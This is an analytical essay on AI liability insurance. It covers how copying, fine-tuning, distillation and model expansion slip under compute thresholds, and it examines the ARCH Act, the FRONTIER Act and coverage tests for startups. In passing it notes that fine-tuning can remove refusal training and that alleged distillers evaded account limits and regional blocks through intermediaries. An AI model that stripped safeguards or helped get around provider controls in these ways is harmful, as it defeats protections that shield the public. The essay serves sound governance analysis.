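A duty on the developer works best while the developer controls its models. Other people can download a published model, retrain it, or train a smaller model to imitate it. These methods give them much of the original's ability at a small fraction of its cost, and most would use far less compute than a threshold would cover.

### Four ways to reuse an expensive model

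The simplest way to acquire a trained model is to copy it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads the file has everything the training produced. They use no training compute and need only hardware to run the model.

Fine-tuning starts from the same file. The new owner trains the model on more examples, which makes small changes to its existing parameters. The model already has a general grasp of language and code, so a few thousand examples can give it a specialised skill. They can also undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

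Distillation doesn't require the weights, because a paying customer can collect a model's answers:

1. The student's developer writes or gathers a large set of questions.
2. The teacher model answers them, ideally showing its reasoning.
3. The developer discards the poor answers.
4. The student trains on the rest until it gives similar answers to new questions.

The teacher's developer has already done the trial and error that led to good answers, and the student learns only from the results. In a related method called kickstarting, the student learns from teachers and from its own attempts. One kickstarted system needed about a tenth as many steps to match a system trained from scratch, and eventually beat that system's final score by 42%.

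Model expansion turns a small trained model into a larger one. A developer adds new parameters and continues training. The original parameters preserve the earlier training, so the enlarged model improves faster than one of the same size trained from scratch.

The table applies Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates to a model that took 1.01 × 10^26 operations to train, just above the American threshold.

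| Route | Compute relative to the original | New operations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | None | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | Usually under 1% | Under 10^24 |
| Distillation | About 10% | About 10^25 |
| Expanding a smaller model to the same ability | 24% to 80% | 2.4 × 10^25 to 8.1 × 10^25 |

The distillation estimate is the least secure. It rests partly on student models about ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller model is not necessarily as good. In the most direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving rather than a tenfold one. Many of the other examples are small language models from before 2024, whose developers were not trying to measure savings.

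### A student below the threshold

Suppose the expensive model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 42 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example. Another company buys access and has the model write 500 billion tokens of worked answers. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this uses

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (500 × 10^9) = 4 × 10^23 operations.

The company then trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the teacher's answers, which takes another 9 × 10^24 operations. The total of 9.4 × 10^24 is less than a tenth of the American threshold and below the European one. If the tenfold saving is right, the student could perform nearly as well as its teacher, but a compute test would require insurance only from the teacher's developer.

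A company can do the same with its own models by training a teacher far above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either cover any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute, or apply a threshold ten times lower to distilled models.

A rule that covered every model distilled from a large one would include many harmless projects. For example, a shop that trains its customer-service model on 2,000 answers from a leading chatbot would have to buy insurance. To exclude such projects, the rule would need to set a minimum for either the amount of data taken from the larger model or the ability of the distilled model. But both remedies depend on someone knowing that distillation took place, and the developer has an incentive to describe the data as its own.

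For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos would count the extra compute only when it exceeds 15% of the original. They derive this figure from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute^(−0.15). An improvement of 2% is about the smallest that researchers can distinguish from chance, and it requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%. The calculation is sound for more training of the same kind, but reasoning training gets much more from each operation. The extra training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so a 15% rule would have ignored it altogether.

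### How far behind open-weight models are

Copying and fine-tuning matter more to an insurer when open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, using the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

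| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General index, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
| Length of task, September 2026 | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |

The hacking figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Barry compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's capability index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. The last row comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which fitted a trend to METR's time horizons. By that estimate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can at any given time.

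These lags change from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The lag at release also shows no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

Benchmarks may be biased toward open or closed models, depending on when the tests were written. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks for models of different periods. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so open models trail the best model inside a laboratory by more than it shows.

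Even so, a lag of three to six months is shorter than the term of a typical insurance policy. If a developer bought a one-year policy on the day it released a closed model, the policy would still have six to nine months to run when anyone could download a model with the same score. The insurer would have priced the risk of a model protected by the developer's monitoring and refusals, but by then the same ability would be available without either.

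### What small teams have copied

Cheap imitations first attracted wide attention in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million made it seem that a small budget might be enough. Cloutier and colleagues think hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work. In August 2026, however, they judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had increased Anthropic's revenue.

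AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes several projects by small academic teams, which work on a different scale. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of agents solving programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

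A rough calculation shows how little training the first project needed. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through all of them would take

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (10,750 × 2,000) ≈ 9.3 × 10^18 operations,

or about six and a half hours of work for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $20. With examples ten times as long it would be about $200. Training a model of the same size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 700,000 times as many operations.

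But the low price covers only the last step. Alibaba had already paid for the base model, and OpenAI for the teacher model. In the 2026 project, a model learned one skill, far less than everything GPT-4o could do. AsiaOne points out that distillation cannot copy a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

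For a coverage test, the narrowness is only partly reassuring, because a single copied skill can be enough to cause an accident. A $200 project that copies a teacher model's skill at finding software flaws could matter to an insurer even if the new model remains mediocre at everything else.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests,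 "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across many accounts and cloud providers, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and got around regional blocks through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". The agencies also consider DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data.

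China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the reporter. China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also claimed that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

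When American officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July, several outside researchers objected that nobody had shown proof, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen's report in the South China Morning Post, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026)). The September advisory gives more detail, including the allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, about six weeks before the dispute over K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

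Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The main accusation could still be true, but a court would want better records than this before deciding which model another was distilled from.

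People who know the industry also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If they are right, a rule that covered only distilled models would miss much of the progress that makes open-weight models dangerous. A capability test would avoid this dispute because it would cover any sufficiently capable model, however it was developed.

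### When a modifier takes on duties of its own

The European Commission considers someone who changes another company's model responsible for it if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. As a rule of thumb, the Commission presumes that a change does so if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

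This spares most hobbyists and small businesses, but a fraction of the original compute is an odd measure of danger because it lets outsiders do more to stronger models. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, an outsider could add up to 10^26, the threshold for a frontier model under American law, before the presumption applied. For a model of 3 × 10^23, the limit would be 10^23. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure would face a limit of about 3.3 × 10^24, a thirtieth of the limit in the first example.

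Reasoning training would also usually use less than a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The Commission could still treat the gain in ability as a significant change, since the compute threshold is only a guide, but it would first have to find out about the model.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the one-third threshold applies only to outsiders, because any further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. It also says that an outsider who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification. An insurance law could likewise make each modifier insure the risk it adds, but responsibility for an accident would rarely be easy to divide. If a base model can explain how to make a nerve agent and a hobbyist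 removes its refusals, the harm requires both contributions, and the two insurers will dispute whose client contributed more.

New York considered a direct rule on distillation and then dropped it. Under the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The bill defined distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have avoided this definition by making the new model as large as the original, or by using the original to grade the new model's answers in reinforcement learning instead of training the new model to copy the original's answers.

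The clause would have reached few small firms anyway. The Act's duties fell on large developers, which Cooley notes had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute. A start-up that distilled a leading model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause mainly affected big companies that distilled their own models or a rival's, so its removal in March 2026 matters less than it first appears.

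The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts compute from the original training run as well as from later fine-tuning, so on one reading a published frontier model is still a frontier model after a student fine-tunes it on a laptop. But the student is not a frontier developer, because that term covers only someone who has personally used, or intends to use, as much compute as a frontier model requires. A modified model can therefore count as dangerous under the law while nobody has a duty toward it except, perhaps, the original developer.

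### Testing the ARCH Act on a small distiller

The Future of Life Institute's template bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt nearly everyone downstream of them. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

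Suppose a company with ten employees and $3 million in assets opens hundreds of accounts with a leading laboratory, in breach of its terms, and collects millions of answers. It trains a student with 10^24 operations and sells access to it. A customer's agent, running on the student, then causes $2 billion of damage. The bill settles who pays in four steps:

1. The student is a frontier model if it works across at least two domains, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing catastrophic harm. The definition contains no compute figure, although the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations.
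2. The small company is not a frontier developer, because it never carried out a training run above 10^26. It owes nothing under the Act.
3. The laboratory belongs to the "chain of development", which includes the developer of any base model from which another model was derived by distillation. The text does not ask whether the laboratory gave permission.
4. Each frontier developer in the chain is liable for the whole loss. The laboratory is the only one, so it owes $2 billion.

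The laboratory could argue that its contribution was too remote to be a legal cause, since the bill excludes anyone whose part no reasonable jury could consider a proximate cause. That defence might succeed if the student model had learned only a few harmless skills from the teacher model, but it would be harder to sustain if the student's hacking ability came directly from the teacher's answers.

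The bill leaves other law in place, so victims could sue the small company for negligence and the laboratory could sue it for breach of contract. But the company has only $3 million, so together they could recover 0.15% of the loss. In Shavell's terms the company is judgment-proof, and the ARCH Act does nothing to make it more careful. The bill also cancels any contract that would make an outsider cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act. That rule is meant to protect small businesses, but it would protect this one too.

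| Case | Who is liable under the ARCH Act |
|---|---|
| Firm distils a closed model without permission | The laboratory, for the whole loss, unless its part was too remote |
| Firm distils or fine-tunes a published model | The publisher, for reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release |
| Property damage of $500 million and no other harm | Nobody |
| The original developer never trained above 10^26 | Nobody |

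On the most literal reading, a laboratory whose model someone copied in secret is worse off than one that published its weights. The clause on open weights covers only foreseeable harm and ends after five years, while the general rule has neither limit. A court could avoid this result by treating the open-weight clause as an addition to the general rule, but then the five-year limit would give publishers little protection.

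There is still a reasonable argument for making the laboratory pay, because it can see unusual patterns of requests. The agencies' advisory recommends that companies look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, share warnings with one another, and alter their answers to suspected distillers. A laboratory facing a $2 billion claim would have more reason to take these steps, and its insurer could make them a condition of the policy. This is unfair to a careful laboratory, which would be liable too, because strict liability does not depend on fault.

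The bill does not require anyone to insure. If a legislature added that requirement for frontier developers, it would apply to the laboratory in this example but not to the small company. Requiring the small company to insure too would mean finding it first, and a company that uses hundreds of false accounts is unlikely to report itself.

### Whether liability would end open publication

A company that publishes weights cannot recall them, watch how people use them, or charge for each copy. The ARCH Act would nevertheless make it liable for harm from any model derived from the file. Pistillo and Villalobos noted that by the end of 2024 the Hugging Face website listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama. If a new model had as many descendants, and each had a one in 10 million chance per year of causing a $2 billion disaster, the expected number of disasters over five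 years would be

80,000 × 5 × 10^(−7) = 0.04,

and the expected cost $80 million. With a chance of one in a million it would be $800 million, and with one in 100 million, $8 million. No insurer has the claims history to choose between these figures. A cautious one would charge for the worst or refuse to quote, and a company that earns little from a free model would then stop publishing.

Much would be lost without open models. Mozilla gives examples of users who could not have rented what they needed, including a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Open models also help push prices down. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60% as much. Global Times reports that nearly 200 American start-ups asked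 their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models because they feared becoming less competitive.

Openness also has some safety benefit, as its supporters claim, because outside researchers can study a published model's weights without the developer's permission and look for faults the developer missed. But none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires, so outsiders can study the weights without knowing exactly what the model was trained on.

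The ARCH Act would not directly cover most of these projects. Speech models and crop diagnosis tools are far too small, the bill excludes single-purpose models, and universities are exempt. The Act could still harm them indirectly, because small projects often start from a large company's published model and would suffer if large companies stopped publishing them.

The bill might also miss some of the releases that worry its supporters most. The gallery that accompanies Raschka's article lists Amazon Ergo with 55 billion active parameters. By the 6ND formula, such a model would need about 300 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, twenty times as many as the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Amazon would still be a frontier developer if it had passed the threshold with another model. But a publisher that had never passed it would have no obligations under the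 Act, however capable its open model was, which gives an efficient developer a reason to stay below the threshold.

One argument against the defenders of openness is that excusing the publisher shifts the risk to the victims, who had no say in the release. The Future of Life Institute similarly complains that developers of closed models use contracts to push liability onto small businesses that cannot test or repair the models. The risk to victims is a strong argument for charging someone, but not necessarily for charging the publisher without limit. A cap on liability for each release would give insurers a figure to work with. If each disaster could cost the publisher $200 million instead of $2 billion, the expected losses above would vary far less with the unknown probability of a disaster. Victims would bear any loss above the cap unless the state paid it.

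### Anonymous and foreign users

An insurance policy needs a named customer who answers the insurer's questions, pays the premium and can lose the cover. Someone who downloads a model under a false name doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a hobbyist in a country without an insurance requirement, even if the harm occurs in California. That leaves the model's publisher and the companies that run open models for others as possible customers.

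A domestic publisher could hold the policy, but it would have to cover five years after release, not just one, because the weights stay in circulation. This would be harder to enforce against a foreign publisher. The ARCH Act would apply whenever residents of the state suffer the harm or anyone there can use the model, so a court could find Moonshot liable if it met the compute test. But collecting the money in Beijing would be difficult, and China's government has already rejected American complaints about its AI companies.

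Hosting companies look like a more promising place to require insurance. A model with 1.1 trillion parameters, such as Ergo, takes up about 1.1 terabytes at one byte per parameter, enough to fill 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few hobbyists own such equipment, so they rent it or pay a company to run the model. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March. A state could forbid hosts to run the most capable open models unless the publisher, the host or the customer had insurance. The ARCH Act instead exempts hosts, on the grounds that they do not shape the model.

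A rule for hosts would cover much ordinary use, including use of Chinese models on American computers, and hosts know who pays them. It would be less effective against people who want to avoid it. They could distil the large model into one with 20 billion parameters, which takes up about 20 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics card at home. The copy would be weaker than the original, but its owner could run it without a host, and no insurer would know it existed.

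## Startups and the choice between covering models and covering companies

A coverage test for models has to keep up with every new version, copy and modification. Lawmakers could avoid much of this work by covering companies instead, so that a developer needed one policy for all its models and experiments. This works for the largest developers, which are few and easy to find, but it is much harder to apply to a startup with billions of dollars, ambitious plans and no customers.

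### The case for covering companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compares the regulation of drugs with that of banks. A drug company can rarely make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so American law mostly regulates each drug separately. A failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so many financial rules apply to the whole institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because a model's safety depends heavily on how its developer runs, guards and updates it.

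Some risks don't come from any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal an algorithm and use it to build its own models. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Testing each model separately could miss the danger of connecting them.

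Covering companies would also make self-improvement simpler to deal with. When a model above the compute threshold helps design a successor below the threshold, a law about models has to state whether the successor is covered because of its origin, whether that changes if people helped design it, and whether later generations are covered too. A law about companies can ignore these questions because the same company develops all of the models.

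Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Unlike a test based on dangerous abilities, a spending test of this kind gives developers no reason to avoid looking for those abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also answer two objections. The first is that a company spending $2.4 billion a year could fall below the line by splitting the money among three subsidiaries that each spend $800 million. Courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as "piercing the corporate veil" to reach a company's owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. This is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for three startups that have different founders,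 share some investors and buy services from one another.

The other objection is that dangerous abilities could spread to companies far behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that covering only large developers might then not be enough, and admit they have no very good answer. This gap matters less for their purpose, which is largely to help the government and the public learn about new risks, because the leading companies have most of the information. It matters more for insurance, because a startup outside the rule could leave its victims with nothing to collect.

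### Revenue and spending tests

Most existing laws and bills combine a test of the company with a test of its models. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, sets the same threshold for large developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft, unlike the state laws, also counts a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeds $50 million.

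Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of this draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. The lowest has no revenue requirement, and the upper two require both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Its thresholds in the table come from Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

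| Test | Revenue | Spending or compute |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developer | Over $500 million a year | A model above 10^26 operations |
| Great American AI Act draft, frontier developer | Over $50 million | A model above 10^26 operations |
| Great American AI Act draft, large developer | Over $500 million a year | A model above 10^26 operations |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), base tier | None | A model above 10^26 operations |
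| FRONTIER Act (July text), large developer | Over $50 million in 36 months | The same, plus at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), very large developer | Over $5 billion in 36 months | The same, plus at least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million a year from AI | Generally, a model that used at least $100 million of computing |
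| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | None | Over $1 billion in a calendar year, spent or planned |

The amount of compute needed to reach the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold changes with prices. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, $100 million buys about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. If the rental price halves, the same money buys nearly 10^26, so a model could fall below the threshold just because computing had become cheaper.

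Revenue is a sensible test for reporting duties, because a small company may struggle to pay for reports and audits. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praises the bill for letting smaller innovators build new technologies instead of dealing with red tape. For insurance, however, a revenue test selects the wrong companies, because a developer with no revenue is more likely to leave victims unpaid than one with high revenue, which can pay for many accidents itself.

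Spending is a better guide to how much research a company is doing, but a law must specify which spending counts. The FRONTIER Act includes money spent on security and evaluation. A developer that meets the revenue threshold and has spent $980 million on other AI work could therefore become "large" by spending another $20 million on protecting its models. An insurance law could avoid this by excluding safety and security spending from the total.

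The bill adds together the figures of affiliated companies, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes directly owned subsidiaries. A court might well read the definition more broadly, but adding a few words would remove the doubt.

Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. If a company just below a threshold caused a serious accident, Congress would have to pass another law to cover similar companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, proposes reversing this rule for the compute threshold so that officials could lower it.

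The two federal proposals would also affect state insurance requirements differently. The Great American AI Act draft would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). This would probably block a state law requiring insurance before training. The FRONTIER Act would override state duties only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. An insurance requirement would have a better chance of surviving under that act, unless it also made developers submit to audits.

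The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

### A startup with $3 billion and no sales

Suppose a two-year-old Californian startup has raised $3 billion to build an AI system that designs its own successors. It has spent $100 million a month, or $2.4 billion so far, and has sold nothing. At the chip prices above, a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations would cost about $170 million, and one of 2 × 10^26 about $420 million. The startup can afford either, so it can choose whether to train above or below the American compute threshold.

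| Test | Largest run 8 × 10^25 | Largest run 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic duties | Escapes | Covered |
| SB 53, large developer | Escapes | Escapes |
| Great American AI Act draft, both tiers | Escapes | Escapes |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), base tier | Escapes | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), upper tiers | Escapes | Escapes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Escapes | Escapes |
| California SB 27 | Covered | Covered |
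| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | Covered | Covered |

Only the last two tests cover the startup whichever run it chooses. Both count annual spending and ignore revenue. SB 27 also applies only if the company trains a model using more than 10^25 operations, which either run would do.

The best-known company with similar finances is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. SSI announced that safe superintelligence would be its only goal and product, and it had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. In July 2026, *Congress moves at tech pace* put its value at $32 billion and noted that its website had about 320 words. A company could try to build superintelligence without self-improving AI, so SSI resembles the imaginary startup more in its finances than in its stated method.

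The post's author had called the revenue requirement in the Great American AI Act draft the "Ilya loophole", because a well-funded lab with no revenue could train frontier models without having any obligations under the draft. The FRONTIER Act's base tier partly closes this loophole. A startup above 10^26 operations would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend even its internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

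But a base-tier developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so a startup that never released a model would publish nothing under this rule. It would also avoid the annual audit, the public register and the duty to report catastrophic risks from internal use, which begin at the large tier. The startup in the example has spent more than twice what that tier requires and is outside it only because its revenue is too low.

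A startup with no sales might still pass the bill's $50 million revenue test, because the bill does not define "gross revenues" and a court could count interest as revenue. At 4% interest, a startup whose cash fell steadily from $3 billion to $600 million over two years would earn about $144 million in that time. Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by covering any company that meets either the revenue or the spending test, instead of requiring both.

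A spending threshold this high would not cover a much smaller startup that began with an open-weight model. With $50 million, such a startup could skip the expensive early training and spend its money on running research agents. A lower threshold would cover it, but would also cover many ordinary software companies.

### Why startups have the most reason to gamble

Shavell's argument about people with few assets applies strongly to startups. Suppose a startup has $600 million left and is considering one more experiment, which has a 5% chance of making the owners $10 billion and a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. Excluding the cost of running it, the expected gain is $500 million and the expected harm is $1 billion, so the experiment should not go ahead.

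The startup can lose only the $600 million it has, so it expects to pay 2% of that, or $12 million, and has good reason to proceed. A company with $100 billion in assets would expect to pay the full $1 billion and would decline. The startup has even less reason to be careful as its money runs out. With $60 million left, it would expect to pay only $1.2 million, and it might need a success to survive.

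A company with a high valuation may still be unable to pay damages after a serious accident. SSI's $32 billion valuation was an estimate of what its shares were worth, based on investors' hopes for the company. Those hopes could vanish after an accident, and a court could collect only the remaining cash, equipment and other property.

An insurance requirement would deter the startup's owners from running the experiment only if the required cover reached about $25 billion, half of the possible harm. If the startup had to buy $10 billion of cover at a price equal to the insurer's expected loss, it would pay $200 million, and the experiment would still be worth about $290 million to its owners.

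Large companies are not necessarily more careful than startups. Their assets are also too small to pay for the worst disasters, and they have the staff and chips to run many more experiments. But they usually have an existing business to lose, and most victims of a moderate accident could expect payment.

### How a flat minimum could protect the leaders

The simplest insurance requirement would make every covered developer carry the same minimum cover, such as $10 billion. This would be hardest on small companies, even if insurers priced the risk correctly. The figures in the table are invented for illustration. They assume that assessing a developer costs the insurer $5 million a year, whatever the developer's size, and that the premium equals this cost plus the expected loss.

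| Developer | Research budget | Yearly chance of a $10 billion loss | Premium | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with harmless models | $20 million | 1 in a million | About $5 million | 25% |
| Well-funded startup | $1.2 billion | 0.5% | $55 million | 4.6% |
| Leading laboratory | $20 billion | 1% | $105 million | 0.5% |

The small firm's expected loss is only $10,000, so almost all of its premium pays for the assessment that shows it is harmless. Nearly all of the startup's premium covers harm it might cause. If that part of the premium drives the startup out of business, the rule may have worked as intended, because the startup could survive only by leaving other people to bear its risk. The cost of assessment, by contrast, favours large companies without making anyone safer.

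The leading laboratories might also avoid the premium. If the law accepted proof that a company could pay for accidents itself, a rich laboratory could show its accounts, while its smaller rivals would have to buy insurance. The rich laboratory would still risk its own money, but it would not have to pay an insurer's profit margin or let outsiders inspect its research.

Startups that could not get insurance might sell themselves to a leading laboratory. Victims would then have a richer company to sue, but fewer independent companies would remain, which is close to McCluskey's oligopoly scenario. Others might move abroad or keep their work just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a high spending threshold partly because it would reduce the pressure toward industry concentration. But if the insurance requirement used such a threshold, the companies most likely to be judgment-proof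 would remain uninsured.

### Matching the cover to the experiment

A better rule would require less cover for smaller experiments. For instance, the law could require cover in proportion to a firm's research computing each year, at $10 billion per 10^26 operations. A firm that used 10^23 operations would need $10 million of cover, and one that used 8 × 10^25 would need $8 billion. If the total included computing for failed runs, synthetic data and research agents, a developer could not reduce it by splitting a large run into several smaller ones.

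This would remove most of the burden on harmless firms, especially if they could buy a standard policy without a full assessment. But it shares a weakness of compute thresholds, because a startup that learned to get the same results with a tenth of the computing power would need $800 million of cover instead of $8 billion.

The law could partly correct for this by raising the minimum cover when a system gets permission to change its own training software or reach the internet. A startup would then have to buy more cover before each step, while it could still decide against it. Someone would have to check those permissions, so the rule would cost more to run than one that only counted chips.

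### Pools, cloud providers and investors

Startups could also insure one another. If 40 of them each paid $5 million a year into a pool, it would collect $200 million annually and hold $2 billion after ten years without a claim. That could pay for a moderate accident, but a $10 billion accident would exhaust the pool. The members could promise to contribute more afterwards, though some would be bankrupt by then. Several might also suffer the same failure at once if they had built on the same open-weight model.

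A pool with equal contributions also weakens each member's reason to be careful. A startup whose experiments added $40 million a year to the expected losses would pay only $1 million of it. Charging risky members more would correct this, but someone would have to assess each member's risk. A shared team of assessors may therefore be the most useful thing a pool could provide, as long as members trusted it with secrets they would not show one another.

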